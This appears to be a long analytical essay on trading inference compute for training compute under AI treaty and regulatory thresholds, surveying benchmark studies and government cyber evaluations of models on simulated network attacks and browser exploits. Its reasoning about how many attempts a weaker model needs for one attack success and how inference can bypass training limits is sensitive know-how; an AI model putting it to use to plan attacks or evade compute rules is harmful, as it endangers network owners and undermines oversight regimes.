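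Extra inference generally beat the larger model when expected use was low, and the larger model did better when it was high. If the two options break even at about equal numbers of tokens, 53 times the tokens replace 14 times the training, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training. Measured in computation, the rate is only about 0.5, because each token from the small model takes a fourteenth as much computation. These rates are rough, and the result also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Extra inference did little on problems the small model almost never solved, and the larger model was the better choice for those. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical treatment of sampling with a scoring model, also finds that the advantage of inference over training shrinks as the task gets harder.

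Snell and colleagues compared models that somebody had already trained. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. Training a model with N weights on D tokens costs about 6ND FLOP, and k attempts cost about 2Nk per token of output. A smaller model can therefore make more attempts for the same money. Using over 100 models with fewer than a billion weights each, they fitted the formula

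L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where L is a measure of failure after k attempts and the other letters are constants. The best choice turned out to be a much smaller model with far more data than the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million weights succeeded 49.9% of the time and one with 455 million succeeded 27.3% of the time. Both had the same training compute and the same inference budget, which paid for 27 attempts by the small model and 2 by the large one.

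As k grows in this formula, only the last term shrinks. The size and data terms remain and form the upright of the L. The formula can't be exactly right for huge k, because a model with some chance of solving each problem would eventually solve them all, given the perfect checker that this scoring method assumes. Under a sharing arrangement, a training limit in FLOP therefore constrains a developer less if they plan for plenty of inference. Many small open-weight models already fit such a plan, with a lot of training data for their size. Google's Gemma-7B, for example, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per weight.

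Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, tested whether a model can look up at run time what it failed to absorb in training. They trained five models with between 5.6 × 10^21 and 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, mostly within the range that the MIRI draft treaty would allow under monitoring. They then let each model retrieve passages from the kind of data it was trained on while it answered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Retrieval improved the second-smallest model's score as much as 7.2 times the training compute would have, but the multiplier was only 2.9 for the largest model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval combined with voting over many answers gave a multiplier of about 11 on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same methods raised the score only from 30.6% to 36.8%. These multipliers measure the training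 compute saved but not the inference compute added, so they don't give an exchange rate between the two. They suggest that the gain from this technique shrinks as models grow.

### The August 2026 estimate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, gives the most recent estimate and deals directly with the MIRI draft's limits. It concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, but its data give a lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Perhaps a factor of 14 was mistaken for 1.4 orders of magnitude.

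Even the rate of 1.16 is measured in tokens, and a smaller model does less computation per token. If developers keep to 20 training tokens per weight, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model with a tenth of the training compute has a bit less than a third of the weights. It uses 14.4 times as many tokens, but these take only 4.6 times as much computation, which gives an exchange rate of 0.66. If the two models are the same size and differ only in training data, the rate stays at 1.16. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise substitute for compute.

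Ruiloba Portilla got this figure by pooling public benchmark runs, sorting them into bands by training compute and by tokens, and averaging the ten best scores in each combination of bands. This was not a controlled experiment, because the models come from different developers and years. The training compute of most closed models is also an outsider's estimate. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so two models from bands nominally ten times apart may differ in training compute by 3 to 30 times. That alone would allow a rate between about 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute. The token counts also appear to be totals for a whole run of the benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the models with more training compute would have used about 560 tokens per question and those with less about 8,100. This could be because many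 of the models with less training compute had learned to reason at length and those with more had not. In that case, part of the apparent trade between training and inference is a difference in training methods.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b is cleaner, because the same company released both open-weight models on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23, so the MIRI draft's prohibition line falls between them. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla estimated each model's gain on each test from only two settings of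 reasoning effort.

The larger model generally gained more on the harder benchmarks. This is evidence against inference replacing training most effectively on hard, long tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite from the same result. If the better-trained model gains more from each extra token on those tasks, a recipient with the weaker model falls further behind as both use more inference compute. Using the smaller model can also save little compute per token. It uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token and the larger model uses 5.1 billion, so a token from the smaller model takes only about 30% less compute.

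Ruiloba Portilla's result on plateaus is more consistent. When models were grouped by half-year of release, scores on every benchmark rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks the best scores came at higher token counts than in earlier periods. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the best score. But each curve joins the best runs of many different models, so it can't show where any one model stops improving. The data also leave out repeated attempts with a checker, the technique with the longest span in Villalobos and Atkinson's table.

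Looped language models are one design that shows this kind of plateau. They pass a text through the same layers several times, so a user can add inference compute by adding passes. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reviews work in which the gains run out at about the number of passes the model used in training. In this design, at least, training limits how much inference compute is useful.

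### A worked example

Suppose the supplier's model took 10^26 FLOP to train and solves a certain kind of task in 10,000 tokens, while the recipient's model took 10 or 100 times less training compute. Suppose also that each tenfold reduction in training compute multiplies the tokens needed by 14.4, the ratio from the August data. To convert tokens into computation, assume that every model has one weight per 20 training tokens, which gives about 910 billion weights for the supplier's model and 290 billion or 91 billion for the recipient's. In the last column, model size instead shrinks as slowly as it does between the two gpt-oss models.

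| Recipient's training compute | Tokens per task | Time on one H100 at full speed | Inference compute relative to the supplier | The same, with sizes as in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the supplier's | 10,000 | 18 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times less | 144,000 | 83 seconds | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 times less | 2.1 million | 6.3 minutes | 21 | 100 |

(At Ruiloba Portilla's stated 1.4 orders of magnitude, the token counts would be 250,000 and 6.3 million.) If these figures held, a recipient could match a model trained with 100 times as much compute by using a few minutes of one chip's time per task. It would still need between 21 and 100 times as many chips as the supplier to do the same amount of work, so the cost gap would remain. Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden?* points out that the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so the recipient's bill in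 dollars would shrink over the years.

This changes if the recipient's model reaches a plateau. Suppose it stops improving at 300,000 tokens, 30 times what the supplier's model needs, which is close to the span in Villalobos and Atkinson's table for answers that are hard to check. A model with a tenth of the supplier's training compute still catches up well before that point. A model with a hundredth does not, because it needs 2.1 million tokens. Using 30 times as many tokens makes up for a factor of about 19 in training compute, so at its best it performs like a model with about a fifth of the supplier's training compute. If the plateau came at 100,000 tokens, even the model with a tenth would fall slightly short. The outcome here depends on where the plateau lies, and the estimates provide much less information about that than about the exchange rate.

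When answers can be checked with little compute, additional inference compute keeps improving results for much longer before they plateau, but at a worse exchange rate. At an exchange rate of 2, a model trained with 100 times less compute than the supplier's needs 10,000 times as much inference compute to match it, or about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP per task. A thousand H100s could perform that computation in three minutes. This is a trivial amount of compute for a single important problem, but a million such problems would take more than the supplier used to train its model.

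### Is inference a loophole in training limits?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue, as Ord does, that a developer can stay below a training compute threshold such as the EU AI Act's and make up the missing performance with inference compute. They estimate that on most tasks, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capabilities usually plateau. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders can replace 3 to 4. They recommend that regulators convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the model's total. Their figures come from Villalobos and Atkinson, so they are not an independent estimate.

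Their own example shows how hard the rule would be to apply. They write that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request, and that a developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and credit the model with two extra orders of training compute, which puts it at 10^26 FLOP, well over the European threshold. The error matters little, since by their account the gains on most tasks have levelled off by then. The starting point is a bigger problem, because such a model needs roughly 10^11 FLOP for a single token. An ordinary answer of a thousand tokens would use 10^14 FLOP, so the rule would already count the model as a 10^26 FLOP model. A workable rule would have to start from the length of a normal answer. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens by default, so their normal use already includes part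 of the two-order gain.

The loophole is real but limited on most tasks. Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model that performs like a 10^27 one implies an exchange rate of 1.33 (four orders of magnitude of inference for three of training), which fits the evidence well. It is doubtful, though, that inference can replace three orders of magnitude of training on most tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson found a span that large only where answers are easy to check, and they estimated that it would take a millionfold increase in inference. Ruiloba Portilla also thinks that plateaus weaken the example, though only slightly, and advises that training limits should account for what inference can add.

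Under a sharing agreement the supplier provides extra inference, so the training limit has to be set low enough to allow for it. If negotiators want to keep out of reach a capability that normally appears at 10^26 FLOP, a margin of two orders of magnitude would put the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which is also the limit in the MIRI draft. If a program can check whether an attempt at the capability has worked, as with an attack on a computer system, the margin grows to three or four orders of magnitude and the limit drops to 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

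## When both sides spend more, does the gap narrow or widen?

Two comparisons are easy to confuse. An exchange rate is based on comparing a weaker model that has a large token budget with a stronger model that has a small one. The other comparison gives both models a large budget, and it usually matters more for a sharing arrangement because a supplier with inference compute to give away presumably has plenty for itself.

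A weaker model with a lot of inference compute can beat a stronger one with little, but the gap between them can still widen when both have a lot. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds 1% of the time for the weaker model and 10% of the time for the stronger, and a program can recognise a success. With 50 attempts, the weaker model succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt by the stronger. If both make 25 attempts, the weaker model succeeds 22% of the time and the stronger 93%, so the gap grows from nine percentage points to 71. With 500 attempts each, both almost always succeed and the gap nearly disappears. The weaker model always needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

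When both sides spend more on a single task like this one, the performance gap first widens and then closes, while the cost gap stays the same. Experiments test different models at different points along this path, which probably explains much of the disagreement among their results.

### Extra compute against a single answer

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five cheaper models, given up to four times the token allowance of a single answer, with Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive Anthropic model that answered once. The benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 jobs on a computer's command line. In mathematics and programming, the cheaper models wrote two or three answers and kept one, or criticised an answer and revised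 it. In the workflows and command-line jobs, actions change the environment, so the models could not simply start again. They either drafted several plans and carried out one, or reviewed their progress every two steps.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the five in all four areas.

| Type of task | Opus 5.5, answering once | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answering once | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best result with extra compute |
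|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% | 77% | 87% |
| Programming | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| App workflows | 93% | 49% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 43% | 10% | 10% |

The cheap model solved 99 of the 100 programming problems with a single answer, so its success there did not come from extra compute. Opus would have solved as many if the test machine had not lacked a common software library. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b better shows what a larger budget can do. It went from 91% to 97% by writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the example tests. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, went from 66% to 81% in the same way.

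In mathematics, DeepSeek's improvement was six problems out of 60, which could be chance given how many comparisons Yang and colleagues made. It also cost more than the stronger model, at $0.176 a problem against $0.103 for Opus. (DeepSeek's off-peak price is about half that, which would make it slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.)

The results on workflows are harder to interpret because the procedure for using extra compute often broke down. gpt-oss-120b failed at some stage of the procedure in 117 of 160 workflows, and MiniMax M2.5 failed in 159. Typically the model returned no plan or made no valid choice between plans, and the software then ended the attempt before the model had done anything. gpt-oss-120b's score therefore dropped from 9% to 2% with extra compute. Scores from single attempts don't have this problem, so the cheaper models did start far behind. Whether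 a working procedure would have helped them catch up is unknown.

A fourfold increase in budget is also very small. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, about 14 times the tokens made up for having a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, four times the tokens makes up for only about a threefold difference in training compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has worked with far larger budgets.

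AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March 2026, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The main test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that a model must complete in order. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps.

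At these rates, an old model cannot make up eighteen months of progress with ten times the tokens. If GPT-4o had gained the full 59%, it would have reached 2.7 steps. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each further tenfold increase would have added about one more step, and GPT-4o would have needed eight such increases to match Opus 4.6's result at 10 million tokens. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the shortfall is much too large for a realistic allotment to cover.

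Extra inference compute may make up for smaller differences between models. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how agents improve over 12 hours or more on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. It reports that the speed at which frontier models improve during a task has doubled about every three months. If that were the only difference between two models, one released six months earlier would need about four times as long to get equally far. A recipient with a generous compute allotment could easily run it for that long.

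### Equal budgets

The first signs that newer models gain more from large budgets came from tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company. Both gave older and newer models unusually large budgets on private sets of cybersecurity tasks, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's case. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that all the models improved, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones had nearly stopped. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so a state could easily afford such runs on tasks it cared about.

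In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work beyond cybersecurity. They tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold, which summarized older parts of long runs and allowed unlimited answer submissions. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. Including earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

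The average gains from going beyond the usual budget were very uneven.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
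| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect how large the usual budgets already are. Averages also hide wide differences between models. On FrontierMath, for instance, the two oldest models reached a plateau early, while most of the later ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. (That comparison rests on only 12 problems.)

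McFadyen and colleagues then asked what had improved from one generation to the next. They distinguished reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of its runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes). Reach grew on all six benchmarks they analysed and reliability on five, but newer models used significantly fewer tokens on only four. If newer models were only more efficient, a recipient with an old model could match them by using more tokens. Within the budgets tested, this would not work for tasks that the old model never solved, and that gap becomes visible only when the newer model has enough tokens to solve them.

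AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) expresses the effect as task length. It uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes four times out of five. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the current frontier's from about 2 hours to about 14. The gap between them therefore grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours, but the ratio barely changed, from about 3 to 3.5.

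The ratio between two models' horizons grows more with a larger token budget when the models are further apart. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. If that rate applied here, a model a year behind the frontier would have a horizon about 6 times shorter at 2.5 million tokens and about 17 times shorter at 50 million.

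These estimates are shaky for the longest time horizons. The longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. By May, the best models were solving nearly all of the long tasks even with the small budget. The trend is also an average, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

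The clearest case of a gap that widens as tasks get longer comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI found the same with 50 million. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. With 100 million tokens, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the long attack than its results on short tasks suggest. A run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model, so a recipient could afford about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but it would gain little if nearly all of them stopped at the same step.

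AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so its results probably underrate them slightly. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a specific skill needed at step 12 or lost track of a long task. A better scaffold might fix the second problem.

Together, AISI's experiments make a good case that the gap widens with equal budgets on long tasks that current models can only partly do. However, they compare generations of models, which differ in more than training compute. A newer model may do better in long runs because of a larger base model, better data or reinforcement learning on similar tasks, and the experiments can't distinguish between these causes.

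### Longer tasks need more tokens

Why would a larger budget favour the stronger model? Part of the answer is that the number of tokens a task requires grows with its length. AISI collected 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task AI models can complete. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve it. The relation is roughly

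tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

Doubling the length of a task thus multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. So ten times the budget gives a model enough tokens for tasks 10 to 27 times as long, if it is able to do them.

AISI gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures don't fit the formula well. With an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the figures imply about a thousand times as many. The exponent is the better guide because it comes from the data, though AISI stresses that individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

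A small token budget therefore makes models look more alike. If a task needs 30 million tokens, two models with 2.5 million each will both fail, even if one of them could do it with more. With 50 million each, that model succeeds and the other still fails. For example, no model completed the 32-step attack, which AISI now thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Similarly, in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than any earlier one had.

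Tokens are only one of the limits. The frontier horizon rose sevenfold when AISI multiplied the token budget by 20, while the formula allowed at least a twentyfold rise. Some of the shortfall may reflect different standards of success, because the formula describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed once, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. But a model that makes a serious mistake every few hours will not complete a week's work, even with enough tokens for it.

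### Where more tokens change little

HealthBench is the clearest exception. It consists of medical conversations, and a second model grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, more than 600 times as much, the score rose by 0.3 points. All six models, old and new, had stopped improving within the first 16,000 tokens.

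The models mostly did not use the millions of extra tokens. The scaffold ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and nearly every HealthBench run ended this way. A model that cannot test its advice soon has nothing new to add. AISI, like Ord, concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

Trying several times did help on HealthBench when the grader picked out the best answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of all runs. The best answer in a run succeeded 14 percentage points more often than the first, and dividing the budget between ten independent runs and taking the best answer raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. But a patient has no such grader. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the last answer, results fell, because models often replaced a good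 answer with a worse one.

If a recipient mainly wants medical advice or similar services, a larger compute allotment would let it run more conversations but probably wouldn't make them much better. The difference in quality between its model and the supplier's would stay about the same.

### When the weaker model catches up

The best evidence for a narrowing gap comes from short security challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a public collection from hacking competitions. A model solves a challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. They allowed up to $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what each model would have scored if stopped at $0.80.

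| Model | Solved for up to $0.80 | Solved for up to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 55.6% | 74.4% |

With more money for each model, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek's model shrank from 15 percentage points to 8, and DeepSeek's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 21 points to 12. In each pair, the model that was behind gained more, whether it was open or closed. One would expect this near the end of the path in the invented example, where the leader has little left to solve.

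GPT-5.5 failed only 7 of its 117 attempts, and Kassianik and colleagues count all seven as refusals to help with hacking, so Cybench is too easy to show how much better GPT-5.5 might be. Equal spending also doesn't mean equal compute, because DeepSeek's tokens are cheap. DeepSeek v4 Flash used tools 145 times per attempt on average and GPT-5.5 about 21 times, so despite the equal dollar limits, the comparison is closer to one in which the weaker model has a larger compute budget. Because of this extra work, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost more per solved challenge ($1.45) than GPT-5.5 ($1.16).

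Refusals complicate such comparisons. Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the study, scored zero because it refused every challenge, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. Fable's score tells us nothing about its ability, but it does realistically reflect what an ordinary customer can get from it. In that respect, a recipient running open weights may be ahead of a customer of the best closed model.

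Kassianik and colleagues found no such catching up in defensive work. They asked models to investigate two past intrusions by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, while Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with the lower limit. However, the exercise is old and public, so the models may have seen it in training. Opus 4.8 got half of the points from the questions alone.

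Another defensive task gives the opposite result. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), who work at a security company, tested 26 models on turning reports about intrusions into rules that detect them. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages and gives no credit for unfinished work. Raising the limit to 300 messages lifted DeepSeek v4 Flash from 0.51 to about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-5.3-flash, an open-weight model, ranked first with a score of 0.74 and cost $2 to run on all 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in a separate run, so the top few models should be treated as roughly tied.

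Much of this improvement came from letting slow models finish. Most of the closed models already finished within a lower message limit, so more messages could not change their scores. The result supports the limited claim that, on a moderately long task that strong models complete comfortably, a recipient with open weights and enough patience can do equally well.

Reasoning questions with a single answer don't show a widening gap either. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, compares models at different settings for how long they reason. Moving from the low to the high setting roughly doubled the odds of a right answer for many models. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini gained slightly more than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Pro, which ranked near the top, gained almost nothing from its highest setting.

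How each side divides its compute between runs also affects the gap. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it, older models gained more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one long run. This is partly because newer models have less room to improve, but they also make better use of a long run. So the gap is more likely to narrow if both sides spend extra compute on many short attempts than if both spend it on a few long ones.

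### Do long runs keep paying off for the best models?

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to how much strong models gain from longer runs. Without such a limit, the gap on hard tasks would keep widening as budgets grew. The study gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a solution can always be improved. Three of the systems used closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and one used Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

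Their yardstick is what an agent would gain by starting over many times and keeping the best result. Suppose one team makes n independent attempts and another makes m attempts with the same system. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale used in chess, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points, so making ten times as many attempts is worth exactly 400 points, whatever the problem.

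Early in a run, several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were building on their earlier work. All of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens. But when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, every system was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three runs scored 264 points higher than a single long run and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

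Beyond that point, the owner of a strong model gains no more from continuing a run than from starting new ones, and the owner of a weaker model can start new runs too. The widening that AISI measured up to 50 million tokens may therefore not continue indefinitely with current models. Newer models could reach that point later, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether stronger models do. *EdgeBench* reports that continuous runs beat independent restarts in its tests, so the turning point seems to depend on the task and the length of the run.

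*EdgeBench* offers a formula that helps to separate two ways of being behind. Averaged over many tasks, an agent's best score after time t follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If a recipient's model has the same S_max as the supplier's and a longer t_mid, it is only slower, and the gap shrinks once both run long enough. If its S_max is lower, some gap remains however long both run. The formula fits the averages of all five tested models very closely over 12 hours, and of two models over 72 hours. S_max is nonetheless an estimate about a future that nobody has observed, and a new scaffold could change it.

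### One success in ten

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. One of those American models completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and another in seven.

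By average progress, Kimi K3 is well behind. But an attacker needs only one success. If the true rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs three. The supplier keeps roughly a tenfold cost advantage, and the threshold gap for this particular task has closed. (One success in ten tries is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to over 40%, so the number of attempts is very uncertain.)

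Counting attempts in this way overstates the weaker model's ability when failure has consequences. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real attack, the first failed attempt might alert the victim, who could then block the way in before the second. Retrying is much safer for work that an attacker can do in private, such as looking for flaws in a copy of a program.

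Kimi K3 did less well on that kind of work. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control over what the program does, the most serious outcome, on any of the tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. A model that succeeds a few percent of the time could also fail in all 41 tries, and a larger budget would then turn some failures into successes. If Kimi K3 cannot gain full control at all, the supplier keeps that capability to itself no matter how much inference compute it shares.

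## What does training supply that inference cannot?

A model's weights determine whether it fails at a task often or always, and only training changes the weights. A recipient can run its model for longer, but it generates every extra token with the same weights.

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets the model apply it to a task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives pre-training even more weight in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness it. If so, a recipient with a weak base model has little intelligence to harness, even with a huge allotment of inference compute. Developers' own test results support this much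 better for some abilities than for others.

### Knowledge

DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model knows less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs".

DeepSeek's next release allows a closer look because it includes two models of different sizes trained on nearly the same amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller model, Flash, uses 13 billion weights for each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Pro uses 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Flash and 9.7 × 10^24 for Pro, about four times as much. DeepSeek tested both models with no reasoning and at the longest reasoning setting.

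| Test | Flash, no reasoning | Flash, longest reasoning | Pro, no reasoning | Pro, longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 23.1% | 34.1% | 45.0% | 57.9% |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.1% | 34.8% | 7.7% | 37.7% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 49.1% | 56.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

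In mathematics, reasoning lifts Flash to within half a point of Pro. On factual questions, Flash at its longest reasoning setting still scores below Pro without reasoning. DeepSeek expected this, since a model with more weights retains more of its training data. A model can derive a theorem from other theorems, but it must have learned where a minor politician was born. Reasoning does raise factual scores somewhat, probably because it helps the model recover partly learned facts. Repeated attempts don't help, because a checker would already need the answer to pick the right guess.

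However, a big training budget doesn't guarantee wide knowledge, because developers also choose the training data and the size of the model. On the same factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about 46% and 45%, well below DeepSeek's Pro.

A model can also look facts up. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25.1% from memory and 40.8% with a search engine, above the 37.7% that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored from memory. Gemini scored 45.8% with search, so its lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5 when both could search. The results for V4-Pro are mixed. With search and programming tools, it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.4 points instead of 6.7, but trailed Opus 4.6 by 4.9 points instead of 2.3.

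A recipient can replace much of a model's missing knowledge with a searchable library, which needs no training compute. This works for facts written down somewhere the recipient can access, but less well when the model lacks the background to know what to search for or to tell a good source from a bad one. That may be why retrieval helped so little with graduate-level science in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

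### A better chance on each attempt

Reinforcement learning mainly raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A recipient of inference compute could instead make more attempts, and an influential experiment suggests this might work surprisingly well.

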